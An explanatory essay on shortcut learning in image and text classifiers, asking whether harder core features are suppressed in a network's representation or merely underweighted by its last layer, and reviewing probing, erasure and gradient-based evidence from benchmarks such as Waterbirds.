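# Are harder features missing from a neural network's representation, or present and ignored?

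## Two explanations for a network's reliance on a shortcut

Shortcut learning is a neural network's tendency to base its predictions on a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of its butterfly pictures also contain flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, include the person who caught it. A network can do well on these pictures by detecting flowers and anglers, but it will do badly on a butterfly on a brick wall. Networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays turned out to rely on metal markers that differed between hospitals.

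We can see failures like these in the network's answers, but we can't tell from the answers what causes them. Training may have left the network without any usable internal encoding of the butterfly, or the encoding may exist but have too little influence on the network's answer.

### The two parts of a classifier

To separate these possibilities, researchers cut the network in two just before its last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write a classifier as a composition of two functions, *h*(*e*(*x*)). The first, *e*, is the feature extractor: every layer except the last. It turns the input *x* into a vector of numbers, the representation. The second, *h*, is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results:

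score(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*

Here *w* is the vector of weights and *b* is a constant. With several classes, each class has its own weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, one score is enough, and its sign determines the prediction. Any more complex computation happens in the extractor, because the last layer can only form weighted sums of the extractor's outputs.

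In this literature, "feature" usually means a property of the input, such as the species of a bird, rather than an entry in the representation vector. A core feature reliably determines the label, even in situations the training data hardly cover. A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they controlled both kinds of feature. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut, because Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the training birds of each kind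 on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for finding such subsets of the data automatically, lists the resulting numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group, meaning a combination of a label and a value of the shortcut. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 images.

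Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over all training images, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. A rule that used only the background would fail on just 240 images, one in twenty, so its average accuracy would be 95%. But it would misclassify every waterbird in a forest. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst, which would be zero for this rule.

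Real networks fall between that rule and a reliable bird classifier. After standard training, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the low figure reflects a failure to generalise from those few. Worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on the training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 74.9% with one set of choices and 24.1% after a tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Since none of these figures is zero, the background cannot have been the only thing that influenced the predictions.

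Three other benchmarks recur in this research, and their shortcuts come from collected data, not from scissors and paste.

- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether a person is blond. The shortcut is gender, since Izmailov and colleagues put the share of women among the blond people at 94%.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which tends to go with contradiction.
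- CivilComments consists of 450,000 comments, which a model must sort into toxic and non-toxic. Mentions of a demographic identity serve as the shortcut, and *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the dataset, scores models on 16 groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the two labels.

These shortcuts are less tidy than a pasted background. In CelebA, being male almost rules out being blond, but about three quarters of the women in the training set are not blond either, so gender is informative in one direction only. In CivilComments the shortcut is weaker still: in the training data that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, about 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest. Standard training nevertheless leaves a wide gap on all four datasets. These are their results, in percent:

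| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| MultiNLI | relation between the sentences | negation words | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | toxicity | mention of an identity | 92.1 | 55.6 |

### Why the better predictor can lose

In Waterbirds, the bird gives the right label every time and the background 95% of the time. If networks chose features by accuracy alone, they should rely little on the background. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain why networks rely on it anyway by distinguishing a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. For a feature with value *z* and a label *y* of +1 or −1, they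 define it as the probability that *y* equals the sign of *z*. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A "harder" feature here means a less available one, though it may well be more predictive than the easier one.

Researchers tested the distinction on artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability separately. They made a feature more available by giving it a larger amplitude in the input, or by scrambling its competitor with a stack of random nonlinear layers. When the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, but the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. In synthetic images, a larger object had the same advantage over a smaller one.

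That result suggests why a network easily picks up the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the bird. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. When they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's, the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than an optimal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each restored some of the accuracy. So availability helps explain which feature a network uses, but not whether the network still represents the other one.

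### A missing feature and an underweighted one

Suppose the representation of a Waterbirds image holds just two numbers, (*s*, *c*). The shortcut entry *s* is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The core entry *c* should be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The last layer computes a score with a weight of 1 on *s* and 0.1 on *c*, and a positive score means "waterbird".

One network has learned an extractor whose core entry is always zero. In the other, the core entry is correct for every image, and the only fault is that its weight is too small. The table shows the results for all four groups in both networks, and then in the second network with its weights changed to 0 and 1.

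| Image | Core entry missing: representation | Score | Core entry present: representation | Score | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −0.9 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.9 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1.1 | −1 |

Before the change of weights, both networks make the same four predictions and are wrong on the two mismatched groups, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The new weights make the second network right on all four groups. No choice of weights can do this for the first network, because its extractor maps a waterbird on land and a landbird on land to the same vector, (−1, 0). Both birds therefore get the same score, and one of them must be misclassified. Replacing the linear layer with a more powerful classifier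 would not help either, since any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

The toy example is simpler than any trained network. A real representation has many entries, none labeled "bird", and the information about the bird may lie in a combination of them. That information may also be faint, so that even the best weights would recover the right answer for most images but not all. Still, the two networks in the table are the two extremes, and explaining a particular failure requires working out where it falls between them.

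### The experiment that posed the puzzle

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reported a case in which the harder feature seemed to have no effect. They made each image by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top of a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Either half is therefore enough to identify the class, but telling a zero from a one is far easier than telling a car from a truck. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, could still classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when given nothing else.

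To find out what a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image. This breaks the link between that half and the label and leaves the other half intact. The networks could no longer separate the classes when the digits were randomized, but randomizing the photographs didn't change their predictions and barely changed the distribution of the scores behind them. All four network designs they tried behaved this way.

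Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One straight cut separates the positive and negative examples in a simple feature, while in a complex one they alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs several pieces. A network trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones used only the simple one. After they removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex features from the same number of examples, which rules out a shortage of data or capacity as the cause. Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was right only 95% of the time and the complex features were always right, so their accuracy on test data stopped at about 95%.

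The randomisation test does not show that the networks never learned the complex features, because it measures only how far a feature affects the network's output. It does give strong evidence that the photographs had almost no effect. In terms of the toy, even a weight of 0.1 on the core entry would have shifted the scores slightly, and Shah and colleagues saw practically no shift. That result would occur if the core entry were always zero, or if it were informative but had a weight of zero.

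One part of their work does examine a network's internal weights. It concerns a network with a single hidden layer, trained on artificial data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and a great deal of noise. They prove that training builds up the hidden units' weights on the simple feature and leaves those on the three-band feature close to their small random starting values. This supports the first explanation for that network, but the proof does not cover the four image networks, which have many layers and whose internal representations nobody had yet examined. Examining those representations requires a different kind of measurement, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's frozen activations to see whether they contain the feature.

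### What depends on the answer

If the core feature is present but underweighted, retraining only the last layer can fix the problem. Deep Feature Reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the extractor and fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a large ImageNet network. If the core feature is missing, a new last layer can't use it, so the extractor itself has to be retrained with different data or a different training objective.

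Retraining only the last layer relies on the assumption that the representation still contains the harder feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, note that this assumption lacks a theoretical justification, and they prove that in a small two-layer network a nearly perfect shortcut suppresses the harder feature. The representation and the last-layer weights can also both be at fault, in which case a new last layer would correct only the part of the error that comes from the weights. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) treats the promotion of the shortcut and the degradation of the core feature as separate processes, and finds that neither is confined to a single layer in the vision models it examines.

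## How to tell whether a feature is represented and whether it is used

Unlike the toy example, a trained network has no entry that plainly stands for the bird, so researchers check whether a simple classifier can recover a feature from the representation and whether that feature affects the network's output. A feature can be easy to recover but have little effect on the output.

### Reading a feature with a linear probe

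Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to recognise an object's shape, texture or colour. They then froze the weights, recorded the activations of an upper layer for many images, and fitted a linear classifier to predict one chosen feature from those activations. This is a linear probe. For a feature *z* with two values, it is ordinary logistic regression:

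P(*z* = 1) = σ(*v* · *e*(*x*) + *a*)

Here *e*(*x*) is the frozen representation, *v* and *a* are the probe's weights, and σ turns a score into a probability. Fitting changes only *v* and *a*. The feature's decodability is the probe's accuracy on new inputs. Researchers can probe for any feature they have labels for, so they can test a Waterbirds network for the background as well as the bird.

The probe has the same form as the network's last layer, so if it recovers the bird, some choice of last-layer weights would too, as in the second toy network. But on the Waterbirds training images, a probe for the bird could reach 95% accuracy by using the background, so researchers need images in which bird and background vary independently.

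### Missing for one reader, present for another

A probe can fail even when the information is present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, an invertible network's input can be computed from its representation, so every property of the image is still there in some form, though a linear layer may be unable to extract a given property.

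The smallest example uses two bits, *p* and *q*, and a representation that simply holds both, (*p*, *q*). A linear layer can read either bit: the score *p* − ½ is positive exactly when *p* is 1. Now let the feature be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. A linear layer computes *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*q* + *k*, and the score has to be positive for XOR = 1 and negative for XOR = 0:

| *p* | *q* | XOR | Condition on the score |
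|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *k* < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *k* > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *k* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *k* < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for XOR = 1 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*k* > 0, and adding the two for XOR = 0 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*k* < 0. No weights satisfy both. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero and assigns every case a probability of one half, even though the two bits determine the answer.

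Adding one more entry, *r* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1), solves the problem. This entry is 1 only when both bits are 1, so the score *p* + *q* − 2*r* − ½ is right in all four cases. The new entry puts the information in a form that a linear layer can use, although it adds no information, because *p* and *q* already determine its value.

So calling a feature "missing" always means that a probe of a given power can't recover it. No probe could recover the bird in the first toy network, whereas a linear probe can't recover XOR from (*p*, *q*) but a nonlinear one can. A linear probe is the right choice when the question is what the last layer could do, because it can apply any rule that the last layer can.

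Earlier in the network, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that a feature is unused, because the later layers are nonlinear and may use information that the probe can't read. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. The computation depends on intermediate results that a simple probe can't decode. The method is too slow for most practical purposes, and nobody suggests that image networks work this way, but it shows that we can't in general conclude that a feature is unused because a simple probe fails to find it.

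### What to compare a probe's accuracy with

The lowest baseline for a probe is chance, or the score from always guessing the most common label. Even this baseline can considerably change how good a probe's accuracy looks. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) probed BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, for six grammatical properties. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, had the highest accuracy, 93.5%. But most words are not part of a name, so always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. The probe for broad parts of speech scored slightly lower, 92.3%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored only 31.8%.

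Decoding a feature above chance shows that it is readable, but not that training put it there. Random weights scramble an input without destroying all the information in it, and Hermann and Lampinen could decode shape, texture and colour above chance from untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe recovered parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, and with 96.3% accuracy from a version whose context-reading layers still had random weights. To learn what training added or removed, researchers have to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

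Many networks start from pretrained weights, and for these the pretrained network is another baseline. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI and probed them for the tense of the main verb. The probe on their simplest encoder scored 83.7% when the encoder started from pretrained word vectors and 60.1% when it started from random ones, where chance was 50%. Much of what the probe found therefore came from the pretrained word vectors. Likewise, a Waterbirds network that starts from ImageNet weights may already represent birds before it is trained on Waterbirds.

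The strictest test compares the ordinary network with one trained on data where only the shortcut, the background, predicts the label, so learning the type of bird doesn't help. If a probe decodes the type of bird equally well from both networks, its success on the ordinary network is no evidence that standard training taught that network anything about birds.

Whether training appears to have improved or suppressed a feature can depend on the baseline. Suppose a probe recovers the bird with 70% accuracy from the untrained network, 90% from the pretrained network, and 80% after training. Training has then improved the feature relative to the untrained network but suppressed it relative to the pretrained one, since suppression means lower decodability than the stated baseline. If accuracy after training were exactly 70%, this would count as a failure to learn relative to the untrained network,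 because the feature would be no more decodable than before. A probe may still be able to read a feature that was suppressed or not learned in these senses. In one experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a probe could read an easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training could add at most two percentage points.

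### Two objections to probes

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

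| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. The probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that it relied less on memorised words there.

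Critics have questioned the random-tag control more than the concern behind it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags although other tests rated it highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. A representation that identifies a word in effect contains that word's random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This measure also accounts for the effort of fitting the probe. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

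This objection matters less for retraining the last layer than for linguistics. A linguist wants to know whether the network worked out parts of speech by itself. Someone who plans to retrain the last layer wants to know whether a linear classifier can learn to recognize the bird from the representation, and it does no harm if the classifier does some of the learning. The objection does apply to any claim that training taught the network to represent the bird, and answering it requires comparing the network with the untrained and shortcut-only baselines.

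The other objection, which is more serious here, is that a feature may be decodable yet play no part in the network's decisions. Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training sentence encoders on a part of MultiNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They then probed for tense on ordinary sentences, both in these encoders and in encoders trained on the same number of unfiltered pairs. All the accuracies were between 78% and 83%, and the two sets differed by at most two points. With random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but the encoders trained only on the past tense still did about as well as the others.

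Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a *c*, although smaller networks kept less of this information. They conclude that a negative probe result can mean more than a positive one. Probes remain useful, they add, for judging what a later user of the representation could extract, however the information got there, and retraining the last layer is one such use.

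### Testing whether the output depends on the feature

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between represented and used information one of five principles for their field. They recommend changing the information to see whether later computations change too. The simplest way is to change the input. Shah and colleagues did this by randomising their digits and photographs so that one feature at a time became uninformative. If accuracy and scores stay the same after this change, the network does not use the feature.

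Researchers can also put two features in conflict, as in the mismatched images of Waterbirds, and check which one the prediction matches. This shows which feature is stronger, but it can hide the weaker one's influence. In the second toy network, the prediction matched the background in every conflict, so counting predictions would suggest that the bird had no influence. But changing the bird moved the score by 0.2, compared with 2 for changing the background.

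Some features are hard to change in the input alone. Nobody can easily alter a sentence's grammar and leave its words as they were. Elazar and colleagues therefore erase the feature from the activations, a method they call amnesic probing. They fit a linear probe and take its direction *ŵ*, a vector of length 1. Then they remove whatever lies along that direction from each activation vector *h*:

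*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*) *ŵ*

They fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction as well, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Finally they pass the altered activations to the rest of the network. Removing directions does damage of its own, so they also remove equally many random ones for comparison. BERT's accuracy in predicting words was about 94% before any erasure. These are their results, in percent, for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict:

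| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
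| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing information about broad parts of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample. The top row is weak evidence because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

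BERT may still have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, since erasure tests only the computation that comes after it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing the ends of phrases did lower its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%. Erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

A common shortcut is to remove only the first probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose the activations hold the same feature twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read the feature perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, and stays the same if it reads the second. The feature is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

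Jiang found the same in trained sequence models. In one that tracked the nesting of brackets, removing a single direction reduced accuracy on the task by about a third, but a refitted probe still scored 100%. In two pretrained models, full erasure reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had barely affected one model, but full erasure eliminated almost all of its accuracy.

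Erasure of this kind removes only what a linear probe can find. Later parts of a network may also compensate for the damage, as Hu and colleagues note of attention heads in language models, so a small effect can understate a feature's role. Both problems are smaller just before the last layer, where only one linear step remains.

### Combining the two measurements

With a reader and a baseline fixed, the two measurements give four combinations for the core feature:

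| | Changing the feature changes the output | Changing it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable from the representation** | The network uses the feature | Neglect |
| **Not decodable from the representation** | Probably a faulty measurement | The feature is missing |

The first toy network lacks the feature, while the second represents it but doesn't use it (neglect). When a feature is missing, comparing against the baseline of how decodable it was before training shows why. If it was more decodable then, training suppressed it; otherwise, training failed to learn it.

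The lower left cell should be empty when the probe and the last layer take the same representation as input. A result there suggests that the probe had too few examples, or that the change to the input altered something else. For instance, a new background may also change the lighting around the bird.

Real measurements fall between these categories, and a feature can be both suppressed and neglected. For example, training may lower a feature's decodability from 90% to 80%, and the last layer may then give too little weight to the information that remains.

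### Why a large share of the representation does not mean heavy use

Many analyses judge a feature's importance by how much of the representation's variation it accounts for, without testing whether the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this assumption by giving an easy and a hard feature the same role and comparing how much variation each accounted for.

A network with four hidden layers learned to compute two features from lists of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends XOR to four bits. The remaining inputs were noise. The network had a separate output for each feature, and the features were statistically independent, so it could not use one to predict the other. Training continued until the network got both right on every test example.

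They then measured each feature's share of the variance in the last hidden layer. For this they ran a regression in the opposite direction to a probe, predicting the activations from the feature's value *f*(*x*):

*R*² = 1 − mean ‖*W f*(*x*) − *e*(*x*)‖² / mean ‖*e*(*x*)‖²

Here *e*(*x*) has its average subtracted, and *W* holds the regression weights. An *R*² of 1 would mean the feature accounts for all variation in the activations. In the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network computed both perfectly.

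A last layer can make up for a tenfold gap in variance with a weight about three times as large, because variance grows with the square of a signal's size. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used the hard feature's smaller signal. They took the average difference between representations with and without the hard feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about the hard feature on every test example and didn't change its answers about the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. The same method also flipped answers about the easy feature, but it took a larger shift.

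A network can represent a feature outside its directions of greatest variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two directions would have wrongly suggested that the hard feature was missing.

Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest arose because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, each of which produces different activations. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

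The easy feature did not always dominate the representation. When ResNets, a common type of image network, were trained on pictures of single objects, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in the representation than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. With moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, some training algorithms produced representations that slightly favoured the hard feature. These exceptions limit any rule about which feature will account for more variance, but they give no reason to treat variance as a measure of how much the network uses a feature.

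A feature's share of the variance did affect how much a new classifier relied on it. Lampinen and colleagues froze the trained representations and fitted new classifiers to a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both predicted the label only weakly, but relied much more on the easy feature when both predicted it strongly. A large share of the variance can therefore influence what a newly trained last layer will use, even though it is a poor guide to what the existing network uses.

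One objection is that the two features never had the same role, because computing whether a count is odd takes more steps than copying an input. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences in the representation reflect real differences between the features, but argue that common methods of analysis still mislead. They add that testing whether a feature is used does not fully solve the problem, because researchers tend to test the features that already stood out, and a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of another.

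The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and each feature had its own output. In shortcut learning, the core feature and the shortcut predict the same label, so a network can do well in training using only one of them.

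## Evidence that training suppresses harder features in the representation

Shah and colleagues measured which features their image networks used, but didn't test which features the networks represented. In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen probed networks before and after training. Their experiments are the main evidence that a harder feature can be missing from the representation.

### Features that the task does not need

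Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of images in which they could vary each feature separately. A Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, filled with one of ten textures. A Navon image shows a large letter, which counts as the shape, made up of small copies of another letter, which counts as the texture. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one feature while the others varied independently of it, and then probed the upper layers for every feature.

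The untrained networks already carried a good deal of information about the features. In the Trifeature images, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet decoded colour perfectly. On the Navon images, probes on the same layer identified each of the two letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance.

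Training made the target feature more decodable, unless it was already at the ceiling, and made the other features less decodable, though they stayed above chance. For example, a network trained to recognise shapes lost some of the colour information it had before training. Training therefore suppressed some features relative to the untrained network, but those features were useless for the task. A core feature is useful, so a more demanding test would use two features that both predict the label.

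### Two features that predict the label equally well

For that test, Hermann and Lampinen tied two features together in the training images, so that, for instance, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. A network could then solve the task with either feature or both. In both architectures, colour ended up much more decodable than shape, and shape much more decodable than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks.

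The less decodable feature sometimes ended up less decodable than it was before training. When shape and colour both predicted the label, this happened to shape in two of AlexNet's upper layers. When shape and texture both predicted it, this happened to texture in one upper layer. This is the clearest case of suppression in their work, because training removed some of the information about a feature that predicted the label perfectly.

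It matters which layers lost the information. AlexNet's last layer takes its input from a layer called fc7, where Hermann and Lampinen list no loss. The evidence is more direct for ResNet-50. The supplementary material for *What shapes feature representations?* shows that shape also fell below the untrained level in the pooled activations, which are the input to ResNet-50's last layer.

They also tried weaker links between the features. One feature always determined the label, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (chance for ten values) and 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. The second feature did not become steadily more decodable as the link grew stronger, as they had expected. Its decodability stayed at or below the untrained level, by roughly the same amount, until it rose slightly above that level at 0.9. When a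 perfect predictor was available, a moderately informative feature was preserved no better than an uninformative one.

### An easy feature against a more reliable XOR

In those images, at least one feature was perfectly reliable. Shortcut learning is more puzzling when the harder feature is the better predictor, so Hermann and Lampinen also built a dataset in which they could separately control how difficult a feature was and how well it predicted the label. Each input was 32 bits. The first 16 contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The last 16 contained a hard feature, the XOR of two of those 16 bits.

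To make each example, they chose a label. For each half of the list, they then flipped that label with a set probability to get the value of that half's feature, and drew a random half with that value. XOR agreed with the label 90% of the time in every condition, while the easy feature's agreement ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured how much it relied on each feature, using data in which the other feature was uninformative.

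When the easy feature and XOR disagree, an ideal classifier would follow XOR as long as the easy feature's predictivity was below 0.9. At 0.8, for example, the easy feature favours its label by odds of 4 to 1, while XOR favours the other label by 9 to 1. The trained networks relied on XOR when the easy feature was a weak predictor, but at 0.8 they already relied more on the easy feature. This lowered their accuracy, since the easy feature alone is right 80% of the time and XOR 90%.

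Probes on the final hidden layer could reliably decode XOR only when the network used it, which showed that these networks were not computing XOR and then ignoring it. The easy feature, by contrast, was fairly decodable even when it had no predictive value.

A linear probe can fail to detect XOR even when both of its bits are present in the representation, so Hermann and Lampinen also tried probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, fitted to 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better than the linear probes, and their accuracy also dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive. Yet a probe could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when the bit was in the half of the list whose feature was useless.

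These findings are compatible. Suppose a probe reads each of the two bits correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. Combining the readings gives the right XOR when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A modest loss of information about each bit therefore causes a large loss of information about their XOR.

Whether this counts as suppression depends on the baseline. In a run that the supplementary material follows through training, a probe could initially decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, but XOR only at chance. Training couldn't make XOR less decodable than that, so relative to the untrained network, the missing XOR is a failure to learn. But a network trained on the same number of examples with an uninformative easy feature did learn to use XOR. Competition from the easy feature must therefore have made the difference,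 so relative to that network, XOR was suppressed.

### How a learned shortcut weakens the training signal

The usual explanation is that the easy feature removes the errors from which the network would have learned the hard one. It follows from the loss. For a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a score *f*(*x*), standard training with the logistic loss minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−*y f*(*x*))). Gradient descent then changes each weight θ in proportion to

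mean of *q*(*x*) · *y* · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂θ,  with *q*(*x*) = σ(−*y f*(*x*))

The factor *q*(*x*) is the probability the network currently gives to the wrong label. When the network already classifies an example correctly and confidently, *q*(*x*) is near zero, so the example hardly changes any weights, including those that could build a second feature.

A training set might contain 100 images like those in Waterbirds, 95 of them with a matching background. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of one half, so *q* is 0.5 for every image and the total is 50. The network learns the background first because it is easy. Once it has fitted the background as well as it can without using the bird, it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the background. Now *q* is 0.05 for the 95 matching images and 0.95 for the other 5. Each group contributes 4.75, for a total of 9.5.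 The training signal for the bird has fallen to 19% of its initial strength, and half of it comes from five images.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general rule. If the shortcut has predictivity λ and the network has fitted it optimally, the gradient for the core feature shrinks by a factor of 4λ(1 − λ):

| Predictivity of the shortcut | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
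|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gradient for the core feature | 100% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 19% | 4% |

When a shortcut predicts the label perfectly, the network's confidence can keep growing and the remaining gradient approaches zero. This was true of the images where shape and colour both determined the label.

The rule fits part of the XOR experiment. When the easy feature's predictivity was 0.65, the network learned it first, then learned XOR, and relied less on the easy feature as it did so. The formula predicts that XOR kept 91% of its gradient in that case, and that it would keep 64% at a predictivity of 0.8, which should slow learning but not stop it. Memorisation is probably another cause. The network had more than 50,000 weights and only 256 training examples, and the easy feature misclassified about 51 of them. Those 51 examples supply half of the remaining signal, and a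 network of that size could fit them one by one using the irrelevant inputs, which would leave little signal for learning XOR.

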